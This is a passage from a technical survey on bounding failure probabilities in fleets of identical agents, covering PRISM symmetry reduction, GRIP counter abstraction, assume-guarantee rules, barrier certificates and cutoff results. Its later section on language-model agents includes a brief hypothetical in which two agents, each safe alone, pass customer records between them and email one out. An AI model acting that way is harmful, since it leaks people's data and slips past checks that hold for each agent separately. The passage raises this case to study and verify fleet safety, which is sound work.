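| Ethernet collisions | 6 | 8 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 8.4 million | 88 minutes |
| Randomised consensus | 10 | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 million | 5.3 hours |
| Byzantine agreement | 12 | 20 | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 91 million | 12 minutes |
| File sharing | 5 | 7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 13 million | 59 minutes |

Without reduction, PRISM ran out of memory on the Ethernet protocol with seven or eight processes, on Byzantine agreement with 16 or 20, and on file sharing with six or seven. On consensus with 12, 14 or 16 processes, it had not finished after 24 hours. The reduction also saved time on models that PRISM could already check. With ten consensus processes, the check took 7.7 hours on the full model and seven minutes on the reduced model.

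A smaller model does not always have a smaller diagram, because sorting removes most of the rows but also some of the regularity that keeps a diagram compact. The diagram shrank by about half for the largest Ethernet model and by more than 80% for the largest Byzantine model, but it grew by a factor of five to ten for file sharing. Checking the file-sharing model was still faster, because PRISM's faster method needs memory in proportion to the number of states, and the quotient has far fewer states.

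### Counting agents in the program itself

Donaldson and Miller (2006), in *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking Using Generic Representatives*, avoid building the full model by using a form of counter abstraction. Their tool, GRIP, rewrites the program before PRISM reads it, replacing the individual agents with one counter for each local state. For example, a command by which a working agent degrades becomes a command that requires the "working" counter to be above zero, lowers it by one and raises the "degraded" counter by one. The resulting model has the same structure as the quotient, and PRISM can analyse it with its existing algorithms.

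Conditions that refer to other agents must allow for the fact that the counters include the agent itself. For example, if a degraded agent may hand over its task only when another agent is also degraded, the new program must check that the "degraded" counter exceeds one, not zero.

For Markov chains, GRIP also writes N copies of each command, because PRISM chooses among the ready commands with equal probability. If 40 agents are working and one is degraded, a working agent should be 40 times as likely to move next, but a single command for all the working agents would make the two equally likely. The copies require the counter to exceed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1, so exactly 40 of them are ready when 40 agents are working. An MDP needs only one copy, since the scheduler makes the choice.

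One of Donaldson and Miller's test cases is a leader election protocol with the same dimensions as the example fleet. It has 100 processes with three local states each, and counting the processes in each state reduces the model from 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ states to 5,151. The protocol is so regular that PRISM could check even the full model, but this took 46 minutes, compared with 0.7 seconds for the version with counters. With 120 processes, PRISM ran out of memory on the full model.

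Donaldson, Miller and Parker, in *Language-level Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2009), extended GRIP to agents with several variables and to fleets with several types of agent. They compared it with the sorting algorithm on seven case studies. GRIP produced smaller diagrams in four and built models faster in four. Its advantage was greatest for the election protocol with 140 processes, where it built the model in 2.2 seconds and the sorting algorithm took 18 minutes. The sorting algorithm was faster for seven file-sharing processes with 32 local states each, where the check took eight minutes, compared with 17 minutes for GRIP.

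GRIP generally works better for many simple agents, and sorting works better for a few complicated ones. GRIP needs a counter for every local state, however few agents there are. In a mutual-exclusion protocol with four processes and 16 local states, it replaces four variables with 16 counters, and the resulting diagram is larger than the full model's. The sorting algorithm has to build the full model's diagram first, and it can leave duplicate choices behind. In the two-process example, it keeps both of the scheduler's options in state 00 even though they have become identical. Donaldson and colleagues found that such duplicates slowed the checks of the consensus and Byzantine protocols but didn't affect the results.

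The two methods should produce quotients of the same size, and in most published results they do. Byzantine agreement with 16 processes is an exception. The full model has 1.9 × 10¹⁶ states in both the 2006 and 2009 papers, but the quotient has 12 million states in the first and 110 million in the second. The reduction factor for that case is therefore uncertain by about a factor of nine.

Counting is the natural choice for the 100-agent fleet with three local states, unless the agents have to act simultaneously. The 2009 version of GRIP did not support commands that several agents carry out together.

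### Questions about a particular agent

An operator can't use counts alone to find the probability that a particular agent fails, such as agent 17, which holds a secret key. Emerson and Sistla require every relabelling used in the reduction to preserve the property as well as the model. Here, only relabellings that keep agent 17 in place qualify, so the analyst models agent 17 individually and counts the other 99 by state. The quotient then has 3 × C(101, 99) = 15,150 states, about three times as many as before. Finding the probability that agents 17 and 63 both fail requires modelling both individually, which takes 9 × C(100, 98) = 44,550 states.

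Singling out one agent also lets us check some requirements that apply to every agent. For example, the operator might have to repair any agent within a day of it degrading. The counts show that the operator has repaired a degraded agent, but not which one. *Replication and Abstraction* solves the same problem for processes waiting to enter a critical section by checking the requirement for process 1 only. Any other process could be relabelled as process 1, so the result holds for all of them.

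Without names, it is also hard to express fairness, the assumption that a scheduler keeps giving every agent turns. Donaldson and Miller needed that assumption to prove that every election eventually produces a leader, but could not combine it with the reduction, so they instead checked that the highest probability of electing a leader is 1. Fairness doesn't affect a safety bound with a deadline of T steps, because a fair scheduler can skip an agent for all T steps and run it later. A bound without a deadline still holds if the assumption is left out, but it may be looser, because the worst case then includes schedulers that never run a monitoring agent.

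Sorting agents by local state no longer finds a unique representative of each orbit when agents store one another's numbers. If every worker stores its supervisor's number, for example, swapping agents 17 and 63 also changes the local state of each worker that reports to either of them. *Replication and Abstraction* reports no polynomial-time method that finds a unique representative in every case. A tool can ignore the stored numbers when it sorts and keep several representatives for some orbits, which uses more memory but does not change the computed probabilities.

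### When the declared symmetry is wrong

Kwiatkowska and colleagues identified the symmetric components by hand. PRISM has included their algorithm as a command-line option since version 3.3, and to use it, the user specifies how many modules come before and after the symmetric block. According to *Replication and Abstraction*, as of 2010 PRISM did not check whether the modules in the block were symmetric, and the results could be unpredictable if they were not.

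Such an error can arise with just two agents. Suppose that in each round agent A fails with probability 0.01 and agent B with probability 0.5, independently, and that failed agents stay failed. The probability that both have failed after two rounds is 0.0199 × 0.75, or about 1.5%. Now suppose the analyst declares A and B symmetric. The algorithm keeps only sorted states, with "working" before "failed", so it records any single failure as a failure of the agent listed last in the file. If B is listed last, the agent still working after a single failure is always the reliable one, A, and the result is 1.2%, which is below the true risk. If A is listed last, the result is 25.7%.

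If the agents are symmetric, their order in the file does not affect the result. Reversing the order is therefore an easy test of symmetry, although matching results do not prove it.

A more reliable approach is to use a modelling language that rules out asymmetry. In GRIP's input language, a command can refer to the agent that carries it out, to shared variables, or to all the other agents of a type together, but not to an individual agent by number. Donaldson and colleagues prove that agents of the same type are then always interchangeable in the model. A coordinator can have its own type, so that only the 99 workers are interchangeable. Murφ, an older model checker that does not handle probabilities, has a data type for process numbers, which a program can test for equality but cannot add or order.

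Tools can also look for symmetry automatically, for instance by analysing which processes communicate with which, but finding all of it can take a lot of computation. A command that treats agent 1 differently does not break the symmetry if the system never reaches that command, but checking this can require searching the full model, which the reduction is meant to avoid. Practical tools therefore examine the program text instead and sometimes reject a symmetry that exists. All these checks examine the model, so they cannot detect that a deployed agent no longer matches its template.

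### Agents with many local states

PRISM's developers released version 4.9 in August 2025 and 4.10 in January 2026. Version 4.11, from October 2026, added linear programming as a way to solve MDPs. The solution method still matters after a reduction, because a tool has to compute the probabilities on the quotient. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that most entrants in tool competitions use variants of value iteration, the repeated backward calculation described earlier. This computation is easy with 5,151 states, but for realistic agents the main obstacle is usually the size of the template.

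In an example from *Replication and Abstraction*, a ten-line program with seven yes-or-no variables can have 1,280 local states. Four copies have 2.7 × 10¹² global states. An orbit of four agents has at most 4! = 24 members, so the quotient still has 1.1 × 10¹¹ states. For 100 copies, the quotient has about 10¹⁵⁴ states. The survey describes a tool called Boom that stores only the nonzero counters, and 100 agents can have at most 100 of these. Boom therefore avoids handling 1,280 counters at once, but the number of orbits stays the same.

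To compute an exact bound for 100 language-model agents, an analyst has to summarise each agent in about six local states. A model that includes an agent's full memory and history of tool calls has far more. A small enough Markov chain of the kind used in *ProbGuard* and *SafetyDrift* could serve as the template for each agent.

Summarising can hide differences in risk. Suppose an agent fails in the next step with probability 0.001 if its memory is clean and 0.01 if it contains a misleading document, and the template merges the two conditions into one state. The average would be wrong for both, and the bound could be too low if the misleading document persists. If the analyst instead lets the scheduler choose between the two probabilities at every step, the maximum over schedulers is a valid upper bound for the more detailed model. But if every additional failure makes the bad event more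 likely, this maximum uses 0.01 for every agent in that state at every step, even if misleading documents are rare.

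## Building a fleet bound from a proof about one agent

Compositional verification avoids building a model of the whole fleet. An analyst proves a property of one agent, states what the proof assumes about the agent's surroundings, and then shows that the surroundings meet those assumptions. If the agents are copies of one template, the same proof can apply to all of them. The template can then have far more than six local states, because each calculation covers only one agent.

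### Assumptions and guarantees

In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010), Kwiatkowska and colleagues write the basic statement as a triple, which in simplified notation is

⟨A ≥ a⟩ M ⟨G ≥ g⟩.

The triple means that whenever component M is part of a system in which A holds with probability at least a, G holds with probability at least g. The assumption A and the guarantee G are safety properties, each represented by a small automaton that reads the system's actions and signals an error after a forbidden sequence. The triple must hold for every scheduler under which A holds with probability at least a. If M needs no assumption, the first part of the triple is ⟨true⟩.

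The simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A ≥ a⟩
2. ⟨A ≥ a⟩ M₂ ⟨G ≥ g⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨G ≥ g⟩

Here M₁ ‖ M₂ is the parallel composition of the two components. A may refer only to actions of M₁, and G only to actions of M₂ or actions that appear in A.

In the paper's example, a controller should send a device a warning before it sends a shutdown signal, but it omits the warning with probability 0.2. After a warning the device always powers down correctly, and without one it fails with probability 0.1. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown signal" and G be "the device never fails". The controller alone satisfies A with probability 0.8. To check the device alone, the analyst treats the arrival of a warning as an open choice and considers every scheduler that sends one with probability at least 0.8. The worst of them sends it with probability exactly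 0.8, so the device fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. By the rule, the pair satisfies G with probability at least 0.98, which is also the exact value for the full model.

Checking the device takes more than ordinary model checking, because the scheduler must keep one probability high while making another as low as possible. Linear programming solves this problem in time polynomial in the size of the device's model combined with the two automata. This step doesn't use the controller's model, so the method saves the most work when A is much simpler than the component it describes.

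The rule is sound because every scheduler for the pair induces a scheduler for the device alone. The induced scheduler picks each action with the probability that it comes next in the full system, given what has happened to the device so far. A and G therefore have the same probabilities under this scheduler as in the full system. The first premise ensures that A has probability at least 0.8, so the second premise gives the bound on G. The argument does not require the controller's errors to be independent of the device's.

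The method's speed and accuracy varied across the paper's two case studies, a randomised consensus algorithm and the Zeroconf protocol, which computers joining a network use to pick an address.

| Model | States in full model | Time, full model | Time, compositional | Error probability, full model | Upper bound, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 processes, 3 rounds | 1.4 million | 5.3 hours | 30 seconds | 0.229 | 0.229 |
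| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds | 2.0 billion | Out of memory | 7.9 minutes | Unknown | 0.0006 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 9.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf with a deadline, 2 probes | 0.7 million | 46 seconds | 89 seconds | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The consensus bounds were exact wherever PRISM could check the full model. The bound for Zeroconf with eight probes was valid but about 9,500 times too high, because an assumption describes only part of the behavior of the component it replaces.

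The hard part is choosing the assumption. In the 2010 method the analyst writes it by hand, and if it is too weak, the second premise fails even when the system is safe. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker generate assumptions automatically with L*, an algorithm for learning automata. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) is an extended version of the 2010 paper with further rules and full proofs.

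### One proof for every copy

The basic rule extends to a line of components in which each one's guarantee is the next one's assumption. Suppose agents pass a document down a line and each edits it. An agent that receives a clean document corrupts it with probability 0.001, and an agent that receives a corrupted document repairs it with probability 0.9. If the document arrives clean with probability q, it leaves clean with probability

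0.999q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.099q.

For q = 0.9988 this is 0.99888, so an agent whose input is clean with probability at least 0.9988 produces output that is clean with at least the same probability. The first agent receives a clean original, so it meets this condition. A proof about one agent therefore shows that the final document is clean with probability at least 0.9988, whether the line has 100 agents or 10,000. Without repairs, the bound would fall with each agent, to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, after 100 agents. Even with repairs, the probability that at least one agent corrupts the document grows with the length of the line.

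One proof can also cover agents that work side by side. Suppose all 100 agents read one file store, which becomes corrupt during the month with probability 0.0005. The probability that the store stays clean and a given agent fails is at most 0.0005, and nobody knows how an agent behaves once the store is corrupt. Each agent then fails with probability at most 0.001, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most 10%. But this sum counts the store's corruption 100 times, and counting it once lowers the bound to 0.0005 + 100 × 0.0005, or 5.05%. This tighter bound requires no more facts about the agents, but the guarantee for each agent must bound failures with a clean store separately.

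An analyst can turn a proof about agent 17 into one about agent 63 by replacing 17 with 63 throughout. This works if both agents run the same template and agent 63's surroundings satisfy the renumbered assumption. The agents do not have to be interchangeable. For example, one proof covers every agent in the ring where agents share files with their neighbours. The resulting union bound is 10%, twice the true probability of at least one failure. A coordinator with different instructions needs a separate proof.

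Kwiatkowska and colleagues also give a rule that uses independence. If two components share no actions and satisfy their guarantees with probabilities of at least g₁ and g₂ respectively, then at least one guarantee holds with probability at least g₁ + g₂ − g₁g₂. If two standby agents each survive the month with probability 0.99, the probability that at least one survives is 0.9999. The independence comes from the model's parallel composition of the agents, so if both share a flaw that the model omits, the true probability could be as low as 0.99.

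The published form of this rule also allows an assumption about each component, and a scheduler can then make its bound false. Suppose agent 1 fails with probability 0.5, and agent 2 fails only if it accepts a hostile request, which by assumption happens with probability at most 0.5. The rule gives a probability of at least 0.75 that at least one of them survives. But a scheduler can make agent 2 accept the request exactly when agent 1 has failed. The assumption still holds, but both agents fail together with probability 0.5, so the probability that at least one survives is only 0.5. The proof multiplies the two failure probabilities, which is valid when neither component needs an assumption but not when a scheduler can coordinate the assumed events.

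### Circular assumptions

In many fleets, each agent's safety depends on the others. Suppose agent 17 writes no corrupt data as long as agent 63 writes none, and vice versa. These two statements do not prove either agent safe, because they also hold if both agents write corrupt data from the start.

The circular rule of Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from a guarantee that needs no assumption:

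1. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A₂ ≥ a₂⟩
2. ⟨A₂ ≥ a₂⟩ M₁ ⟨A₁ ≥ a₁⟩
3. ⟨A₁ ≥ a₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G ≥ g⟩
4. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨G ≥ g⟩

The second component appears twice. On its own, it satisfies only a weak property A₂. That is enough for the first component to satisfy A₁, which lets the second component satisfy G. The proof applies the basic rule to the first two premises and then uses the third. The Zeroconf bounds in the table come from this rule.

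If no agent can guarantee anything useful alone, induction over time can take the place of the unconditional premise. Suppose all N agents start safe and, as long as none has failed, each fails during the next task with probability at most ε, whatever has happened so far. The union bound limits the probability of a first failure during any one task to Nε, so all agents survive T tasks with probability at least

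(1 − Nε)ᵀ ≥ 1 − NTε.

With 100 agents, 50 tasks a month and ε = 0.00002, the probability of at least one failure is at most 9.5%. This bound holds however failures during the same task depend on one another.

This argument doesn't cover what happens after the first failure, when the assumption no longer holds and every other agent may fail too. Its upper limit on the probability of ten or more failures is therefore still 9.5%. If each agent's monthly risk were at most 0.001 regardless of the others, that limit would be 1%. A circular proof is therefore useful for harms that a single failure can cause, but it cannot rule out cascades.

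### When the agents' probabilities are unknown

*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends these rules to the parametric models described earlier. Each triple has a region, the set of parameter values for which it holds, and a rule's conclusion holds wherever the regions of all its premises overlap. For N copies of one template with the same unknown p, all the regions can be the same, so a single proof over a range of p covers the whole fleet throughout that range.

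The overlap can be smaller than the true safe region. In one of the paper's two-component examples, the rule establishes the guarantee for p up to 0.1, whatever the value of a second parameter, but the guarantee holds for p up to 0.25.

The paper also gives a rule for monotonicity. If raising p never lowers the probability of failure in either component, under any scheduler, then raising p never lowers it in the combined system. An analyst who establishes this needs to check only the highest value of p in the range. The rule requires that no transition appears or disappears as p varies, so the range cannot include a value at which a possible failure becomes impossible. The framework had not been implemented when the paper was published.

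Mertens and colleagues also corrected an error in the framework they built on. That framework, like the 2010 paper, defined a safety property as a set of infinite sequences of actions. If a property concerns only actions a and c, and the system performs b forever, the sequence of relevant actions is empty. Under this definition, that is a violation, even though nothing bad has happened. Their counterexample satisfies both premises of the basic rule but not its conclusion. Including finite sequences in the definition makes the rule valid.

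### Barrier certificates

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function that assigns a danger score to each state and whose expected growth limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. It can handle continuous or very large state spaces, because an analyst has to verify a few inequalities but does not have to calculate a probability for every state. A function B that is never negative is a certificate if

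- B(s) ≤ η in every starting state s,
- B(s) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state s, and
- from every safe state, under every available action, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(s) + c.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most η + cT. If we stop the process as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, the expected score starts at no more than η and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most η + cT. The score is never negative and is at least 1 in any unsafe state, so the expected score after T steps is at least the probability that the process has reached an unsafe state.

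For example, suppose a working agent becomes degraded with probability 0.001 per task. On each later task, a degraded agent fails with probability 0.01, recovers with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays degraded. Let the score be 0 for a working agent, 0.02 for a degraded agent and 1 for a failed agent. A working agent's expected score after one task is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. A degraded agent's is 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0198, slightly below its current score of 0.02. The conditions therefore hold with η = 0 and c = 0.00002, and the risk of failure over 50 tasks is at most 0.001. The true risk is about 0.00094.

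A fleet's score can be the sum of its agents' scores. Expected values add up even when the agents are dependent, so the sum starts at no more than Nη and grows by at most Nc per step. It is at least 1 once any agent has failed, which gives the bound

N(η + cT),

or 10% for the 100 agents. If failed agents keep a score of 1, the sum is at least k once k agents have failed, so the probability of k or more failures is at most N(η + cT)/k. These are the same limits as under arbitrary dependence, but they now follow from a local inequality about one template. The bound for any failure reaches 100% at 1,000 agents. The bound for at least a tenth of the fleet failing stays at 1% for every fleet size, because N cancels out.

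The calculation becomes more demanding if agents affect one another. Suppose that, as long as no agent has failed, each agent's expected score after a step is at most

(1 − a)Bᵢ + g × (average score of the other agents) + c.

The constant a measures how quickly an agent recovers, and g measures how strongly other agents' problems affect it. Adding these inequalities over all agents gives an expected total of at most (1 − a + g) times the current total, plus Nc. If g is no larger than a, the fleet's bound on the probability of at least one failure is still 10%. If g exceeds a by 0.01, the excess compounds over 50 tasks and the bound rises to 12.9%. An excess of 0.05 raises it to 42%.

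One local inequality works for every N only if the total influence on each agent stays fixed as the fleet grows. If each additional agent influences every other agent by the same amount, g grows in proportion to N − 1 and eventually exceeds a.

### Certificates for neural controllers

In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to vehicles, drones and power inverters controlled by neural networks. They aim to prove string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one agent to the next. Without it, slight braking at the front of a line of cars can cause a traffic jam further back.

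Each agent has a score Vᵢ, which increases with its distance from the desired state. After one step, an agent's score must be no more than a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' current scores, plus a term for outside disturbances. The weights for each agent must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. The largest score in the system after each step is then at most 1 − ε times the previous largest score, plus the disturbance term. The resulting bound is the same for any number of agents.

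The guarantee covers every disturbance up to a given size but assigns no probabilities to them, so it is not probabilistic. The argument also fails if the inequality holds only for expected scores, because the expected maximum can exceed every individual expectation. For example, if the scores of 100 agents each jump independently from 0 to 1 with probability 0.001, each expected score is 0.001 but the expected maximum is about 0.095. A stochastic version based on the sum of the scores avoids this error, but its bound grows with the number of agents.

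The scores are neural networks. A training program adjusts them, and a verification tool then searches a bounded region of states for violations of the inequalities. Any violations are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the tool proves that none exist in that region. Because the tool works on a learned approximation of the physical system, the inequalities include a safety margin for the approximation error. The margin depends on a known limit on how sharply the true system responds to small changes in its inputs, and that limit would be hard to establish for an agent that reads text and calls tools.

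Two agents are structurally equivalent if some relabelling of the whole network maps one to the other while preserving every agent's neighbours and dynamics. Zhou and colleagues prove that if equivalent agents use the same controller and the system has valid certificates, it also has valid certificates that are the same within each class of equivalent agents. The tool therefore has to check only one agent from each class. Structural equivalence is a weaker condition than interchangeability, and all the agents in a ring can meet it.

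| System | Agents | Training and verifying everything | Reusing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of vehicles | 10 | 1,773 seconds | 1,108 seconds |
| Line of vehicles | 50 | Over 4 hours | 1,108 seconds |
| Drone formation | 6 | Over 4 hours | 1,200 seconds |
| Drone formation | 20 | Over 4 hours | 1,210 seconds |
| Power microgrid | 10 | Over 4 hours | 920 seconds |
| Power microgrid | 50 | Over 4 hours | 1,051 seconds |

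With reuse, the running time barely depends on the number of agents. The retrained controllers also performed better in simulation. Under a large, slow disturbance, the original vehicle controller amplified speed errors between neighbouring vehicles by a factor of up to 4.6, while the verified one kept the factor at 0.993.

Reachability analysis, which computes every state that a system can reach from a set of starting states, can use symmetry in the same way. Suppose a drone's dynamics are the same everywhere, so that shifting its starting point and destination by 100 metres shifts its whole path by 100 metres. An analyst can then compute the reachable set for one drone and shift it to get the set for another. The shifted set shows where the second drone can go but not how likely it is to go there. A probability computed for the first drone applies to the second only if the shift also preserves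 the distribution of random disturbances such as wind.

### Guarantees for language-model agents

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose applying assume-guarantee reasoning to language-model agents. They argue that no single safeguard can certify an agent, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and check on the residents without disturbing anyone's rest. A user layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and policies before the robot observes anything. An operational layer then checks whether the robot is certified for current conditions, and blocks one visit because of a clinical procedure in the room. A functional layer controls the robot's movements as it carries out the plan.

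Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the other two. If all three factors are 0.99, the result is 0.9703. If 0.99 is instead the unconditional probability of each guarantee, and we don't know how the guarantees depend on one another, the lower limit is 3 × 0.99 − 2 = 0.97. Independence therefore matters little within one agent when every layer is reliable. For a fleet of 100 agents, however, a 3% risk per agent gives a union bound of 100 × 0.03 = 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the fleet's risk below 10% by this method, each layer's failure probability must be at most about 0.00033.

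The position paper lists multi-agent settings as an open problem, along with estimating probabilities from dependent data and handling changes after deployment. A fleet complicates even the first layer, which assumes that an authorised user made the request. If agents assign tasks to one another, that assumption depends on another agent's guarantee, and the proof can become circular.

### Undecidability and unsafe combinations

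One objection to such schemes is that agent safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every possible agent whether it will ever cause a specified harm. The proof takes an arbitrary program and constructs an agent that runs it and then causes the harm. An algorithm that could tell whether the agent is harmful could also tell whether the program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general in 1936.

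The theorem applies to unrestricted programs with unlimited memory and no deadline, and to procedures that must answer correctly in every case. The assume-guarantee rules apply to finite models, whose relevant probabilities can be computed. Barrier certificates can cover infinite state spaces, but a search for one may fail even if the system is safe. Both methods are consistent with the theorem, which does rule out a general procedure for checking that a finite model covers everything an arbitrary agent might do. An operator can avoid this problem by restricting the agent, for example with a sandbox that permits only the actions in the model.

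A separate objection is that agents safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose agent 17 can read customer records but not send email, and agent 63 can send email but not read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but if agent 17 passes one to agent 63, agent 63 can email it out. This refutes any rule that infers a fleet's safety from tests of isolated agents.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which combines guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, does not allow that inference. The proof that agent 63 is safe needs the assumption that no message it receives contains customer data. Agent 17 has no such guarantee for the messages it sends, so the analyst cannot complete the proof or certify the pair, which is in fact unsafe. The method would wrongly certify the pair if the model left out the channel between the two agents, because the proof would then not need the assumption.

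Some harms depend on the fleet's total behaviour rather than on any one agent's. If a server fails above 500 requests a minute, an agent that sends at most ten a minute is safe alone, but 100 of them can overload it. An analyst can show that 100 agents are safe by proving that each sends at most five, but a fleet of 200 needs a limit of 2.5 and therefore a new proof. One agent's proof can cover any number of copies only if the guarantee required of each agent does not become stricter as the fleet grows.

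## Bounds for fleets of unknown or very large size

Operators start and stop copies of an agent as demand changes, so often nobody knows in advance whether a fleet will have 100 agents or 10,000. Parameterised verification aims to prove a bound for every fleet size at once. If the size is known but very large, an analyst can also approximate the fleet's behaviour by calculating what would happen with infinitely many agents, but this gives an estimate rather than a bound.

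If agents fail independently with probability 0.001 each, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5% in a fleet of 100, 63% in a fleet of 1,000 and 99.995% in a fleet of 10,000. The only upper bound that holds for every fleet size is 1. In the fleet with the hidden flaw, however, the probability of at least one failure stays below 1% at every size, because no agent fails unless the flaw is present. A useful bound for every size requires a reason like this for extra agents to eventually stop adding risk.

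### Undecidability and cutoffs

The parameterised verification problem is to decide, from an agent template, a model of the environment and a property, whether the property holds for every number of agents. A fleet of any one size has finitely many global states, so a program can check the property for that size. In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the property holds for all sizes. This is because N agents can act as a computer's memory, with each agent storing one symbol. An analyst can design agents that together run a given program and cause a failure if it finishes before the memory runs out. Fleets of every size are then safe exactly if the program never finishes, which no algorithm can decide in general. The problem is no easier for probabilistic models, since they include models without probabilities as a special case.

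Many methods for decidable cases rely on a cutoff, a fleet size at which checking the property settles it for every larger fleet. Suppose a shared file becomes corrupt if one agent writes to it while another is reading it. This error needs only two agents, so if a fleet of two cannot cause it and further agents add no new kinds of behaviour, no fleet can. Cutoffs can be large. For example, the server that fails above 500 requests a minute can handle up to 50 agents that each send ten, so checking fleets of up to 50 agents would not reveal the failure.

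Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove a cutoff result for the interleaved systems described earlier, in which either one agent acts alone or all agents perform the same action together. Checking a fleet of the cutoff size determines whether the property holds for fleets of any size. The properties can refer to every pair of agents, such as "whenever one robot halts, it knows that the other is within the goal region". A fleet of 100 robots has 9,900 ordered pairs, but checking one pair is enough because the robots are copies of one template.

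The theorem does not cover probabilistic safety bounds, because its agents are deterministic and its properties contain no probabilities. It also excludes statements about the next step, and therefore deadlines of T steps, because a property that can count steps can be used to count agents, which makes the problem undecidable again.

Cutoffs are also harder to find in probabilistic models, where every extra agent can change the probability slightly. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), Lomuscio and Pirovano wrote that they knew of no cutoff results for such systems. The closest work they cite is a method for a class of network protocols in which larger networks eventually behave like smaller ones.

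### One abstract model for every size

Lomuscio and Pirovano instead build a single finite model that covers the behaviour of fleets of every size. Their 2019 paper, *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, first presented the method for a single agent template, and they later extended it to several types of agent.

The template is a small MDP with a finite set of local states. In each step the scheduler picks one action, which can involve only one agent, only the environment, one agent and the environment, or all the agents and the environment. The outcome is random, except that agents must respond deterministically to actions that everyone performs. An analyst can get around this restriction by adding a random step afterwards.

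The counter abstraction for a known fleet size records how many agents are in each local state. The version that covers every fleet size records only which local states contain at least one agent. If the property refers to particular agents, such as the one that holds a secret key, the model also tracks each of those agents separately, along with the environment.

For example, suppose a working agent that carries out a task produces a corrupt file with probability 0.01 and becomes degraded. A degraded agent's only action is to write its file to a shared store, after which it is working again. The bad event is that the store receives two corrupt files within ten steps. Initially the abstract state is {working}. When an agent carries out a task, there are two possibilities:

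- If other agents are also in the "working" state, a corrupt file changes the abstract state to {working, degraded}.
- If the agent was the only one in that state, a corrupt file changes it to {degraded}.

In both cases the file is fine with probability 0.99 and the abstract state stays the same. The model does not record how many agents are working, so the scheduler can always choose either version of the action. Lomuscio and Pirovano call the two versions growing and shrinking actions.

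The abstraction loses accuracy here because it doesn't record how many agents are degraded. After a single corrupt file, the abstract state is {working, degraded}. When a degraded agent writes its file, the scheduler can choose the growing version, as if there were other degraded agents, and "degraded" stays in the set. The abstract model can then write a second corrupt file, even though the agents have produced only one. It therefore reaches the bad event if at least one of the first eight tasks goes wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. In a real fleet of any size, at least two of the eight tasks must go wrong, which has probability 0.27%.

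The abstract bound is valid because every scheduler for a real fleet has a counterpart in the abstract model. The counterpart picks each abstract action with the probability that the real scheduler would pick a corresponding real action, given the abstract history. The probability of an abstract run is the sum of the probabilities of all the real runs it represents. Any bad event that the real scheduler causes with probability x therefore has probability x under the counterpart, so the maximum over all abstract schedulers is at least x. If the abstract model meets a limit, so does every fleet with more agents than the property mentions. The procedure then checks the few remaining small fleets directly.

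If the abstract model exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "FAIL", which means the result is inconclusive and the fleet may still be safe. In the example, the procedure confirms a 10% limit for every fleet size but returns "FAIL" for a 5% limit, although the true probability is 0.27%. An analyst could get the exact figure here by recording whether each local state contains no agents, one agent, or at least two. This raises the maximum number of combinations for M local states from 2ᴹ to 3ᴹ, and other examples would need still finer counts.

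The size of the abstract model does not depend on the number of agents, so it can handle more complicated templates than exact counting can. With 20 local states, there are about a million sets of occupied states, whereas an exact model of 100 such agents has 4.9 × 10²¹ states. But each extra local state doubles the number of sets, and the environment's states multiply it further. A template that includes a language-model agent's full memory is still far too large for this method.

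### Bounds from the case studies

In one of three case studies, Lomuscio and Pirovano model transmitters that send messages over four radio channels while other agents try to jam them. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a free channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The table gives the upper limit on the probability that some messages have not arrived when the rounds run out, for any number of transmitters and jammers.

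| Messages to send | 25 rounds | 35 rounds | 45 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1935 | 0.0269 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.5118 | 0.1326 | 0.0209 |
| 12 | 0.9558 | 0.6516 | 0.2620 |
| 14 | 0.9940 | 0.8650 | 0.5089 |

These figures match a simple calculation. If every channel is always jammed and one transmitter makes one attempt per round, the number of successes in 25 rounds is binomial with success probability 0.3, and the probability of fewer than six is 0.1935. Once jammers block all four channels, more jammers do no further damage, so a limit below 1 exists for every fleet size. The model for 14 messages and 45 rounds has about 1.1 million states and 21 million transitions. The tool, PSV-CA, built it in 43 seconds and computed the bound in about four minutes.

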